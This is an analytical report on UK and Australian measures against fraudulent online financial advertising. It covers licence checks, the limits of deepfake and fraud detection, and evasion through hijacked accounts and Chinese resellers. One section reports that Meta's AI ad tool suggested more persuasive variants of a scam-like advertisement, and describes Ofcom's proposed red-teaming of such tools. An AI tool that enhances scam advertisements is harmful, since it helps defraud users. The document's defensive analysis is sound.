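The number of firms to check is small. Six platforms that gave Ofcom figures took on an average of about 1,000 financial advertiser accounts each in 2024/25, or about four per working day, on services that carry millions of advertisements a year. This counts only advertisers that the platforms knew to be financial, so the number would rise if software began to find those that had not declared themselves.

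### Clone firms

A clone firm is a fraud that copies the identity of an authorised firm. Copying is easy because the Register is public. The fraudster behind Harrow Vale Bond Services could type in the real bank's name, address and firm reference number, and every detail would match the Register.

The emailed code is meant to stop this, since the fraudster cannot read the bank's email. Ofcom says platforms should accept an advertiser as authorised only after both steps, because the first shows that an authorised firm exists and the second links the advertiser to it.

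As with any passcode, the platform has to take the address from a source the applicant does not control, in this case the Register. Ofcom's wording, "a domain consistent with" the registered details, leaves some room for a lookalike domain. Platforms can get the registered email addresses only by searching the Register by hand, because the automated connection omits them to prevent misuse. This makes the email check, which stops clones, harder to automate than the check that clones can pass.

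The FCA also described fraudsters who quote a genuine reference number but link to a copy of the firm's website. The platform can counter this by comparing the link in the advertisement with the website address listed on the Register. Neither check would help if the fraudster had taken over the authorised firm's own advertising account.

### Recognising a financial advertisement

These checks begin only once the platform knows that an advertisement is financial. Platforms can ask advertisers to declare this, and honest firms have good reason to do so, but a fraudster can answer falsely.

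Ofcom acknowledges that H2 will "only work effectively" if platforms can detect financial advertisements themselves. It expects them to need software that examines every advertisement before users see it, because human reviewers could not keep up with the volume. When Ofcom published H2 in July 2026, it left detection out and planned a separate consultation on it for the autumn. The draft measure therefore details how to check a licence, but not how to find advertisers who try to avoid the check.

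A licence check still requires content analysis, but the analysis is easier. The software has to determine only whether an advertisement is about money, not whether the offer is false, and an investment scam has to mention money at some point to attract investors. Mistakes also do less damage. If the software wrongly flags a bakery, a reviewer can see that it is not selling investments, and if it flags a bank, the bank can prove that it is authorised. None of this shows how often such software is right.

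Fraudsters can still disguise the subject of an advertisement. Cross-Kovoor reported in *Britain's FCA Calls Out Meta's Failings on Scam Ads* (2026) that a journalist searched Meta's UK ad library on 18 March 2026 and quickly found several suspicious advertisements still running. One began "We paid off our mortgage… in just ONE day!!!" Another posed as a post by an NHS worker who had quit after following financial advice in a BBC News article, and it linked to a fake BBC page. A person can tell that both are about making money, but software that looks for the names of financial products might classify the first as a personal story and the second as news.

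Other scams impersonate a financial firm without offering an investment. The consumer group Which? said in *Google tightens rules to stamp out scam ads* (2021) that it had reported malicious advertisements with fake phone numbers for Revolut, an e-money provider, three times in one year. Which? suspected that Google had not classed the people behind them as financial advertisers. When Which? asked how the new licence rule would deal with such scams, Google replied only that the rule aimed to restrict who could advertise financial services.

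Under H2, a platform that finds an undeclared financial advertisement after it has gone live would suspend it until the advertiser passes the check. This limits the harm, but some users will already have seen the advertisement.

### Google's rule and the fall in illegal advertisements

The main evidence that licence checks work comes from Google, which began to enforce them in the UK on 6 September 2021. Advertisers had to show that the FCA had authorised them or that they qualified for a limited exemption. Harris explained in *Further measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK* (2021) that the rule covered financial products whether or not the FCA regulated them. Google told the MP Stephen Timms in a letter, *Financial advertising and preventing scams* (2021), that the new certification would draw on the FCA's register.

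The FCA reports "close to a 100% reduction" in illegal paid advertisements since Google introduced the policy. If that is accurate, few measures against online fraud have worked as well. But the FCA does not say how many illegal advertisements there were before or after, how it counted them or over what period. It also credits the change to its own work with platforms, which gives it a reason to see the result favourably. Ofcom describes the fall as "initial", which leaves open whether it lasted.

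Before the licence rule, Google had required UK financial advertisers to complete its checks on identity and business operations, and had stopped showing advertisements on some searches that scammers targeted. For 18 months, the FCA had also been notifying Google of additions to the Warning List. If the near-total fall came after September 2021, the licence rule probably achieved something that the identity checks had not. Without figures over time, nobody outside Google can separate the rule's effect from the effect of removing advertisements from those searches.

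Google can also recognise financial advertisements more easily than social media platforms can. Harris wrote that the rule would cover advertisements shown to UK users "who appear to be seeking financial services". A search for "best savings bond" shows what the user wants, so Google can require a licence from anyone who advertises on that search, whatever the advertisement says. A fraudster who hides the advertisement's subject still has to show a licence to reach the most promising victims. Someone scrolling a social media feed hasn't typed a query, so the platform has to work out the subject from the advertisement and the page it links to. I therefore don't expect Google's result to carry over fully to social media.

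Google has since extended mandatory verification of financial advertisers to other countries, including 24 in the European Union and European Economic Area in June 2026, for a total of 42, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication. The expansion suggests that Google finds the system practical to run, but it doesn't show how much fraud the system prevents. A licence check can be no more reliable than the records of the country's financial regulator.

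### The same rule at Meta

In 2022, Meta voluntarily committed to accept UK financial advertisements only from FCA-authorised firms. As written, its rule closely resembled Google's.

In November 2025 the FCA tested how well the rule was working. In one week it found 1,052 advertisements from unauthorised advertisers on Meta's platforms for currency trading and contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements that can lose an investor far more than the original stake. According to Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain*, the FCA had already reported the advertisers behind 56% of them to Meta. When the FCA repeated the test for a week in December, a small number of repeat offenders again accounted for most of the illegal advertisements, though it did not give a breakdown.

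The review covered only two kinds of product, so the total number of illegal financial advertisements was probably higher. The review does not show what share of advertisements for these products were illegal. Reuters could not find out how many Meta carried in those weeks, and Meta did not respond when asked. There is also no comparable count from before 2022, so Meta's rule may have reduced the number of illegal advertisements even though it still let through a thousand a week. The FCA's figure for Google is a percentage fall without a count, which makes it hard to compare with the figure for Meta.

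The 56% matters more than the total because it represents about 590 advertisements from advertisers the regulator had already reported to Meta. Difficulty in recognising financial advertisements might explain why Meta missed an advertiser the first time, but not why reported advertisers could still advertise. To stop them, Meta needed to act on the reports and prevent the advertisers from returning, which requires the kind of ban-matching in H1 more than better software to read advertisements.

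Meta denies ignoring the FCA. Its spokesman Ryan Daniels said the company acts on the vast majority of reports within days. Even if it does, an advertisement can reach thousands of people in that time. A person familiar with the FCA's work told Reuters that the regulator had seen no material difference in Meta's approach despite regular contact.

Advertisements that name a bank should be among the easiest to recognise as financial. Reset Tech, a digital rights campaign group, searched Meta's ad library over two weeks in July and August for advertisements that mentioned Barclays, HSBC or Revolut. Of the 2,913 it found, it classed 51.1% as likely scams because they had at least three warning signs, such as impossible returns or a suspicious web address. Meta called the criteria subjective and said none of the cases could be confirmed as scams. Reuters could not verify the findings, so they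 are weaker evidence than the FCA's review, which only had to establish whether each advertiser was authorised.

### One advertisement in two countries

In Reuters's own test, a reporter created a Facebook advertisement that hinted at returns of 10% a week and submitted it in Britain and Australia. In both countries, Meta asked the reporter to tick a box if the advertisement was for financial services. The reporter left the box empty, as a scammer would.

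In Britain, Meta approved the advertisement, and it ran without further checks until Reuters withdrew it. In Australia, Meta blocked it and asked for proof that the Australian regulator had authorised Reuters to advertise financial services.

Meta could therefore recognise an undeclared investment advertisement before anyone saw it, at least when the offer was as blatant as 10% a week. This is evidence for H2, which depends on that ability. It is harder to explain why Meta used the ability in one country and not the other.

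Reuters pointed to penalties, reporting that Meta risked no fine in Britain for running scam advertisements but faced fines of up to A$50 million in Australia for failing to detect scams. The consumer campaigner Martin Lewis told Reuters that platforms could stop scammers if they spent enough, and that governments should give them an incentive to do so.

The timing weakens this explanation. Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in 2025, but the government had not yet applied it to any digital platform when Reuters published its test in March 2026. The duties on paid advertising in Britain's Online Safety Act were not yet in force either. Meta could expect penalties in both countries but did not yet face them under either law.

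Expected penalties can still affect a company's plans, and Meta may have thought the Australian penalties would come sooner or were more certain. Meta said it caught the advertisement because it had improved how it verifies financial advertisers in Australia, but it did not say what the improvements were or why it had made them. The result may also be due to chance, since Reuters submitted only one advertisement in each country and automated review can be inconsistent.

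Meta's explanation makes it more likely that the difference between the two countries was deliberate than that it was due to chance. It suggests that British users were less protected because Meta had not introduced the same process in Britain, even though the technology existed. The test cannot show whether the law was the reason.

### What Australian law requires

As of December 2026, Australia's legal duty on platforms to check the licences of financial advertisers has not begun, although Ofcom cites the country as already requiring these checks.

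The idea of verifying financial advertisers is several years old. In Australia, losses to scams that began on social media rose 17% in 2023, while total scam losses fell (Australian Treasury, 2024). The country's competition regulator had recommended that platforms verify certain business users, including advertisers of financial products. Some platforms then made commitments under a voluntary code.

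The 2025 Act sets general principles and leaves much of the detail to codes for each industry. According to GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, a licence check for financial and healthcare advertisements was still a proposal in the government's November 2025 consultation. The government designated digital platforms as a regulated sector with effect from 23 May 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026), and published draft codes a few days later.

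Most of the duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page from ASIC, the regulator that licenses Australian financial firms. In August, the law firm Mallesons expected the final codes by the end of the year (*Countdown to the SPF*, 2026). Companies that break the rules will then risk civil penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

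The draft code, the *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—SPF Codes) Instrument 2026* (2026), goes further than H2. Before showing an advertisement for any product or service that requires an Australian licence, financial or otherwise, a platform would have to verify that the advertiser holds that licence. An advertiser claiming to be a registered charity would have to be on the charity register. Platforms would also have to confirm that they had not previously banned the advertiser and that anyone acting for it has the authority to do so.

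Australia's wider rule would make it harder for platforms to recognise which advertisements it covers. H2 requires a platform to know which advertisements are financial, while the Australian draft would require it to know which of thousands of products need a licence, and which licence each one needs. The draft does not yet explain how platforms would do this, and its passage on the method of verification is an unfinished sentence in square brackets. It would also require platforms to review each advertisement for signs of a scam before publication, so Australia, like Ofcom, intends to combine the licence check with content analysis.

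### Products that need no licence

A licence check can work only where the law restricts who may sell something and a public register shows who has permission. Finance meets both conditions in many countries, and it also accounts for some of the largest scam losses. Australians lost A$2.18 billion to scams in 2025, of which A$837.7 million (38%) went to investment scams, according to Mallesons. That figure includes scams that did not begin with an advertisement, but it gives a rough idea of how much fraud a financial register could cover.

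This check does not cover shopping scams, because anyone may sell shoes and there is no register of permitted shoe shops. For these scams, a platform has to rely on the checks in H1, customer complaints and the content of the advertisement.

Licence checks cover some health scams. A platform can look up a pharmacy, and the Australian draft would require it to check any licence that a medical product needs. But many worthless creams and gadgets need no licence. The problem is the claim that they cure arthritis, which a platform can't check in any register.

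Romance scams are harder still for these checks to catch, even when they end in a fake investment. In what Australian authorities call romance baiting, the fraudster builds a relationship with the victim and then typically suggests a cryptocurrency scheme. If an advertisement started the contact, it might have been for a dating service, which requires no financial licence. The investment offer comes later, in a private conversation that the platform's advertising checks do not cover.

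## Detecting fraud and synthetic media in the advertisement itself

Where no licence check applies, a platform relies more on judging the advertisement itself. People often call the software for this "AI detection", a term that covers four techniques that check for different things.

| Technique | Input | Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detector | An image, video or recording | A score | Did AI make or alter this? |
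| Provenance mark or watermark | Data attached to the file, or a pattern hidden in it | A record of where the file came from, or nothing | Did a participating tool make this? |
| Face matching | Faces in the advertisement, and reference photographs | A similarity score | Does this show someone on our list? |
| Fraud classifier | Text, images, landing page and account behaviour | An estimated probability | Is this likely to be a scam? |

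Only the fraud classifier addresses fraud directly. The others can supply evidence, but a platform still has to work out what that evidence means.

### Deepfake detectors

Developers train deepfake detectors on real and fake examples to recognize traces that generating software leaves, such as unnatural textures or small jumps between frames. Researchers often rate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random fake video a higher score than a random real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing has one of 50%.

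*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 2,420 fake videos from seven recent generators, mixed with 271 real ones. Each video shows one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, much like the fake news segments in investment scams. The detectors scored between 44% and 70% on the new videos, down from between 76% and 94% on a benchmark of face swaps and animated faces. One detector scored 14% on videos from the generator Grok Imagine, meaning it usually rated the fakes as more authentic than the real footage.

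Old training data explains much of the failure. Developers had trained all nine detectors on a collection of manipulated faces from 2019. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on videos from a single new generator, its average rose from 76% to 82%, and it scored at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators. On the fourth, Kling, it stayed at about 70%. Retraining on a different generator's videos lowered the average to 72%. A platform therefore has to keep collecting new fakes and can't be sure in advance which ones will improve its detector.

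The test may understate what a large platform could do. It used silent five-second clips, while a platform has the sound, the full video and a huge private collection of past scams to learn from.

People did little better than the software. Volunteers recognised 53% of the fakes and 76% of the real videos. They recognised only 25% of the fakes from one generator, and since they also called 24% of real videos fake, they probably could not tell that generator's videos from real ones. Some detectors scored above 80% on the same generator, so a human reviewer is not a reliable check on the software's results.

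Commercial detectors vary widely in how many fakes they catch. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) tested five of them on 100 images chosen to be difficult, of which 79 were fake. At their default settings, the detectors caught 99%, 84%, 35%, 30% and 25% of the fakes. The three that caught the fewest never flagged a real photograph, while the one that caught the most wrongly flagged three of 21. Two of the detectors that flagged no real photographs still gave fakes higher scores than real images at least 90% of the time, so a customer could catch many more fakes by lowering the threshold for flagging an image. The sample is too small to rank the vendors, but it shows that buying a commercial detector does not guarantee reliable detection.

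Detectors also perform worse on material from real social media than their laboratory scores would suggest. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on a collection of deepfakes shared in 2024. On another benchmark, simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors. A fraudster can make such changes by compressing the video.

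A detection tool can have high accuracy and still be poor at telling real media from fake. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) evaluated commercial tools on real political deepfakes, and one tool had an accuracy of 91% but an AUROC of only 53%. This can happen when most of the test items are of one kind and the tool gives nearly everything the same label.

### Provenance marks and watermarks

A platform's software can look for marks that the makers of AI tools add on purpose, rather than for accidental traces. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach a cryptographically signed record of origin to a file. Google's SynthID hides a signal in the picture itself that is too faint for people to notice.

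Both methods depend on voluntary adoption, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out, so a fraudster can avoid them by choosing a generator that doesn't use them. Taking a screenshot also removes an attached record, though a signal hidden in the picture may survive. The absence of a mark therefore doesn't show that an image is authentic.

Even software that perfectly reads the marks in AI-generated media finds nothing in an unmarked video, so its accuracy matters less than how many scam advertisements carry a mark. A mark shows the platform only that the advertiser used AI, as many honest businesses do.

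Signed records may be more useful for proving that an advertisement is genuine than for proving that one is fake. If the fictional bank Harrow Vale signed all of its advertisements, a platform could treat an unsigned one bearing its logo as suspicious. This would check the advertisement's link to the bank, and it would require the bank's participation but not the fraudster's.

### Matching faces against public figures

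Face-matching software finds each face in an advertisement, converts it to a list of numbers, and compares those numbers with ones from reference photographs. If they are similar enough, the advertisement probably shows a particular public figure. The platform then has to find out whether that person agreed to appear.

Face matching has an advantage over deepfake detection because it works regardless of how the fraudster produced the picture. It can identify a celebrity both in a photograph copied from a newspaper and in a deepfake. Better generators don't help the fraudster avoid a match, because a more convincing imitation is also easier to match.

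Checking advertisements against a list of public figures misses anyone who isn't on the list. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) includes incidents in which synthetic videos of the Governor of the Bank of Italy promoted investment scams. A list of actors and footballers would miss a central banker, and no list can include a doctor or trader whom the fraudster has invented. A matching advertisement can also be legitimate, because celebrities endorse products and newspapers pay to promote articles about politicians. The platform therefore needs a record of permissions or a person to check matches.

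Singapore has made facial recognition compulsory in some of its rules against impersonation, and its home affairs ministry told Reuters that it would widen its verification measures. Published results cover falls in impersonation rather than the software's error rates. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that scam advertisements involving identity impersonation had fallen by 94% in about a year, which shows that a determined government can reduce impersonation. But Taiwan had also made platforms verify every advertiser, built its own AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platforms, and opened a portal for public reports.

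### Fraud classifiers

A fraud classifier estimates how likely an advertisement is to be fraudulent by combining many weak clues. Developers train it on past advertisements that reviewers have labelled as fraudulent or acceptable, so that it learns the patterns that distinguish them. For example, a two-day-old account might advertise an investment, link to a website registered last week, and use wording from a dozen advertisements that the platform has already removed. An honest business might do any one of these things, so the classifier bases its estimate on all of them together.

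*Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* lists account age, behavioural cues and patterns across campaigns among the inputs Google uses. Google says its current AI models understand an advertisement's intent better than its older keyword-based systems did. That should make it harder for a fraudster to escape detection by avoiding words such as "investment".

Landing pages also provide evidence. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of advertisements that imitate news articles, describes a classifier that identified suspicious web domains behind such advertisements with about 93% accuracy. But the classifier can only assess a page it can access, so cloaking can defeat it.

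According to Google's *Ads Safety Report* for 2025, the company blocked over 99% of policy-violating advertisements before they ran. That figure covers every kind of violation, and the total excludes any that Google never discovered, so it does not measure the share of scams that Google catches.

Classifiers also repeat mistakes in the rules used to label their training data. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. According to internal documents in the Reuters series that The Pulitzer Prizes republished, Meta's staff decided that only 23% of the examples broke its policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included designer clothes at 80% off, fake concert tickets, and job offers from people posing as large technology companies. Even a well-built classifier trained on those decisions would accept most of the scams the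 police had reported.

Meta's staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag the account. Meta says it removed the advertisements for other reasons. A platform can fix a gap like this by rewriting a rule, which is much easier than building a better detector.

### Why "synthetic" is the wrong target

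Honest advertisers use AI for the same reasons fraudsters do, so even a perfect AI detector would be a poor way to identify fraud. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives 1,000,000 advertisements, of which 20,000 are fraudulent, and that AI helped make 80% of the fraudulent ones and 40% of the honest ones. The platform can use either a perfect AI detector or a fraud classifier that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest advertisements.

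| | Perfect AI detector | Imperfect fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 16,000 | 18,000 |
| Frauds missed | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest advertisements flagged | 392,000 | 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 4% | About 65% |

Before the platform examines an advertisement, the odds that it is fraudulent are 2 to 98. Finding that it uses AI only doubles those odds, because 80% of fraudulent advertisements and 40% of honest ones use AI. A flag from the classifier multiplies the original odds by 90, because the classifier flags 90% of fraudulent advertisements and 1% of honest ones.

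The result doesn't depend much on how many fraudsters use AI. Even if all of them did, less than 5% of what the perfect AI detector flagged would be fraud. The number of honest advertisers who use AI matters more, and it will probably grow as platforms build AI into their advertising tools.

The share of the classifier's flags that are right depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 2,000 of the million advertisements were fraudulent instead of 20,000, and the error rates stayed the same, only about 15% of its flags would be right. If 31% were fraudulent, the share that Gen's researchers found in their European data, about 98% would be right. If the landing-page classifier, which had 93% accuracy, made mistakes on 7% of both honest and fraudulent advertisements in the original example, about one in five of its flags would be right.

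Deepfake detection is still useful as one of the classifier's inputs. An AI-generated background is almost no evidence of fraud, but a fake video of a real politician recommending a trading site is a much stronger sign, because few honest advertisers would make one.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier outputs a probability, so the platform has to decide how high that probability must be before it acts. Suppose the platform in the example raises this threshold, and the classifier now wrongly flags only 500 honest advertisements but catches only 10,000 frauds. The share of its flags that are correct rises from 65% to about 95%, but the number of frauds it misses rises from 2,000 to 10,000.

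Meta bans advertisers only when it is at least 95% certain that they are fraudsters. At 95% certainty, there is one honest advertiser for every 19 fraudsters, so this threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser does as much harm as leaving 19 fraudsters active. A mistaken ban can badly hurt a business, but it is hard to believe that it does 19 times the harm of a typical investment fraudster. The threshold is easier to understand if Meta also weighs its own lost revenue or doubts that its estimates are accurate.

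But Meta can also charge suspicious advertisers more instead of banning them or doing nothing. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that these penalty bids were meant to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive in auctions. If scam reports fell in tests, as he said, the policy reduced harm compared with letting the same advertisers bid normally, but not necessarily by more than a lower threshold for bans would have.

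Charging higher prices as a penalty could also drive out petty scams and leave the most damaging ones. The advertisers most able to pay are those that earn the most from each advertisement, and a fraudster's earnings are the victims' losses. Meta found that more than half of the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices, and it responded by charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties with the firm.

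The internal documents suggest that revenue influenced how strictly Meta enforced its rules. Some large spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That allowance also had to cover honest advertisements blocked by mistake. For comparison, according to an earlier document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk". Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

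A platform could respond to a middling score without earning extra money from it, either by restricting the account, as under H1, or by demanding proof of identity. An honest advertiser would lose some time, but many fraudsters would not have the documents required. This is one way to combine detection and verification, with the platform using the classifier's scores to decide whom to check.

### Tools that write the advertisement

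In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters ran a test advertisement on Facebook and Instagram that asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% over a year. Before he published it, Meta's Advantage+ feature used AI to suggest ten variants. Some showed AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One added the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system".

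Horwitz declined the suggestions, partly because they would have broken Reuters' rules against false statements. His own version began running within about 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people. If he had accepted the suggestions, Meta would have tested all the variants and spent his money on whichever performed best. For an investment scam, that is likely to be the version that attracts the most victims.

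The platform was both reviewing the advertisement and helping to improve it. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 2* (2026) proposes requiring platforms to test for this problem. The draft duty, which PPC Land identifies as measure F1, covers tools that a large social media or search service offers advertisers for creating or substantially changing text, images, audio or video. It excludes general-purpose AI tools not meant for making advertisements and tools that only make small edits, such as adjusting colour.

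A platform would test each tool before launch, again as soon as practicable afterwards, and then at regular intervals. It could use red teaming, in which testers try to make the tool produce fraudulent advertisements. It would have to measure the results, for example by counting the fraudulent advertisements produced and recording how the testers got past the safeguards. It would then fix or reduce the weaknesses and keep a log for at least three years. A platform that buys its tool from another company would still be responsible for having it tested.

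Ofcom provisionally thinks that platforms' built-in tools for making advertisements add to the risk of fraud, although some platforms told it that theirs do not. One platform reported that, for fraud-related reasons, it had restricted campaigns made partly with its tool. In separate interviews, one advertiser described producing an advertisement with 100 variations in about five minutes. Others felt that platforms nudged them towards the built-in tools by selecting those tools automatically.

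Testing can make an AI tool safer. In an internal evaluation cited by Ofcom, repeated rounds of red teaming and fixes cut one AI model's harmful output by 75% on average. But that model was not an advertising tool, and fraudsters can easily use other software. The UK government supports Ofcom's proposals, including those on testing AI tools, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*. I expect a duty to test these tools would stop platforms from accidentally improving scams, but would not make scam advertisements scarce.

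### The case for relying on detection

Detection can still catch a fraudster who has passed every identity check. Google had verified the advertisers behind the fake Three support lines, but an advertisement that offers help from Three and gives a number that isn't Three's is suspicious whoever placed it. Detection can also catch an account takeover, which verifying the owner's identity doesn't reveal. If a bakery's account suddenly starts promoting cryptocurrency in another country, the change in behaviour is easy to see.

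Detection also causes less trouble for honest advertisers. In the illustrative example, the classifier flags 1% of honest advertisements, while universal verification would require every new business to provide evidence before it could sell anything. That advantage depends on what happens after a false alarm, since a short delay is much less serious than losing an account. Google says its newer AI models cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80% in 2025, which is encouraging, though many could remain.

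Only software can examine advertisements in the volumes that large platforms receive. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 4* (2026) concludes that user reports alone are not enough, because people often fail to recognise fraud, and that many platforms already use automated tools to find most of the fraudulent advertisements they remove. The consumer group Which? has similarly argued that manual reporting is ineffective against fraud in ordinary posts. Ofcom timed its planned consultation on detection to match its wider rules on harmful user posts. It finalised a set of those rules on 16 November (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

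AI also helps platforms defend against fraud. A model that can read a landing page and identify what it offers is harder to evade than a list of banned words, and a platform can apply each improvement to the model to every advertisement at once. Google says its AI models helped it act on four times as many user reports in 2025 as in the year before.

Detection has had some of its most visible successes against celebrity impersonation. When Japanese regulators complained about fake endorsements, Meta's staff identified the names and keywords that people in Japan used to find scams in the ad library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what looked fraudulent. Within a few months they found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. Internal documents obtained by Reuters also describe the aim as making scams "not findable" for regulators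 and journalists, so the results are weak evidence about scams that those searches would have missed. Stone replied that Meta had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Either way, the company could quickly find and remove a known type of scam once it assigned people to look.

The hardest problem for detection is that fraudsters can keep trying. If a classifier catches 90% of scam advertisements and its mistakes are independent, a fraudster who submits ten different versions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through. In practice the mistakes would be related, since similar advertisements tend to get similar scores, but AI makes it easy to try very different ones. If the platform closes the account after the first version it catches, the fraudster has only a 10% chance of running even one advertisement before losing the account. This helps much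 less if the fraudster can open another account as easily as make another video.

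## How fraudsters get past advertiser checks

A fraudster who loses an account can open another in a new name (sometimes called "phoenixing") or switch to a spare one ("lifeboating"). The replacement still has to pass the platform's checks. The fraudster can take over an account that has already passed them, use someone else's identity, or buy ads through an agency that the platform trusts.

### Hijacked accounts

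Account takeover lets a fraudster avoid the checks on new accounts, because the honest owner has already passed them. The fraudster also gains the owner's name and history, and may be able to spend the owner's advertising budget. Users are more likely to trust an advertisement from a brand they know.

Ofcom asked six platforms what share of their fraudulent advertisements came from compromised accounts. The answers varied widely, and Ofcom removed the percentages from the published document. It estimates that account takeovers cause up to tens of millions of pounds of harm a year in the UK. If Ofcom based this on its broadest estimate of the harm from fraudulent advertising, £726–809 million, takeovers account for less than about 14% of that harm.

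That share could rise, because Ofcom expects stricter checks on new accounts to push more fraudsters towards taking over existing ones. Its draft measure H3 would therefore require a security mechanism on every advertising account, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, or a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces the password. Many platforms already offer such protection but leave it optional, and advertisers do not always turn it on.

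Fraudsters can also target the process for recovering a lost account, so a platform has to secure that too. Another measure, H4, would give owners an easy way to report a takeover and require the platform to act quickly. The Canadian air force recruiter whose Facebook account was hijacked estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. By then, at least four more of her military colleagues had lost money. A hijacked advertising account could reach far more people in that time than the unpaid posts on her account did.

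### Stolen, rented and forged identities

Fraudsters can steal an identity, forge one, or rent one from a person with a clean record. Each method requires a different countermeasure. A platform may catch a forged passport by checking it against official records. A stolen passport would pass that check, but the fraudster's face would not match the photograph. Some identity checks therefore include a liveness test, in which the applicant appears on camera while software looks for signs of a photograph, a mask or an AI-generated face.

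A fraudster who rents someone's identity can pass all of these checks, because the real owner can appear on camera. The platform then has to rely on other clues, such as a payment card or device that was also used on a banned account.

Evidence on how often fraudsters use these methods is thin. In 2024 Meta hired Propellerfish, a London consultancy, to study why its business in China produced so many banned advertisements. According to a Reuters investigation republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, the consultants found that fake and stolen accounts were widespread and that fraudsters used AI to generate documents in case Meta tried to verify them. Neither finding includes a percentage. Forgery may have been less common on Meta than it would be under stricter rules, because most advertisers could start advertising with little more than a name and a birthdate.

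A shell company, which has little or no real business, can hide the people behind an account even when its registration is genuine. A platform may know little about even a large corporate customer. Reuters went to the listed address of Beijing Tengze, one of Meta's largest advertisers, and found a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing, where the address did not exist. Business records showed that the company had shut down in early 2025. This does not prove that Beijing Tengze was a shell, but it shows that a platform should look for evidence of a working business as well as a register entry, and look again as the advertiser's spending grows.

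### Meta's agencies in China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned more than $18 billion from these advertisers in 2024. About 19% of that, or more than $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, according to internal documents reported by Reuters.

Meta sells most of this advertising through 11 large agencies, which it calls resellers and pays a commission of roughly 10%. The resellers can share their accounts with smaller agencies, whose clients never deal with Meta. Meta may therefore verify the reseller an account belongs to without knowing which advertiser is using it.

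The resellers' accounts also had special protection. When Meta's software flagged an advertisement from an ordinary account, it often removed it at once. Flagged advertisements from large resellers' accounts kept running until a person reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. Meta staff wrote that the delay gave scammers time to reach a huge audience. One official partner, Yinolink, advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension" on its website.

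Jeff Horwitz of Reuters bought access to this system for his test advertisement offering 10% a week. When he told three intermediaries that his advertisements would break Meta's rules, they charged a slightly higher commission. Each account cost $30 or less to set up, and two came from leading Chinese partners of Meta. In an earlier test without an agency, Meta's systems had flagged an advertisement and quickly shut it down. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the type of account mattered.

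In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team at Meta cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new agencies. It also reinstated 4,000 smaller agencies that it had suspended, as Lazarus reported in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (2025). Meta found that half of the revenue from newly verified agencies came from advertisements that broke its rules. By mid-2025, banned advertisements again made up about 16% of Chinese advertising revenue.

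Meta disputes that it stopped trying. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Stone also said Meta froze the approval of new Chinese agencies again in late 2024 and pays lower commissions to agencies that run too many violating ads. Over 18 months, Meta's systems blocked or removed 46 million ads submitted through its Chinese partners, usually before users saw them. According to Lazarus, Meta's own systems found more than 99% of the reseller-linked accounts it caught breaking its fraud rules.

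Those figures cover only what Meta caught, so they don't measure how much it missed. The share of revenue from banned advertisements is better evidence, and it nearly doubled after the team disbanded. Other changes at Meta may have contributed to the increase, but the earlier fall makes it hard to argue that the problem was beyond the company's control.

Other banned advertising has used the same route. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* cites a finding by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that one of Meta's largest Chinese partners had placed thousands of advertisements for apps that create fake nude images of real people.

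Closing individual accounts does little if an agency can supply more. In May 2025 Meta staff examined 800 accounts that had spent $28 million in a month on advertisements that broke its rules. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, and expected the advertisers to return through other accounts. Meta said the numbers were not final and that it eventually removed many dozens of accounts.

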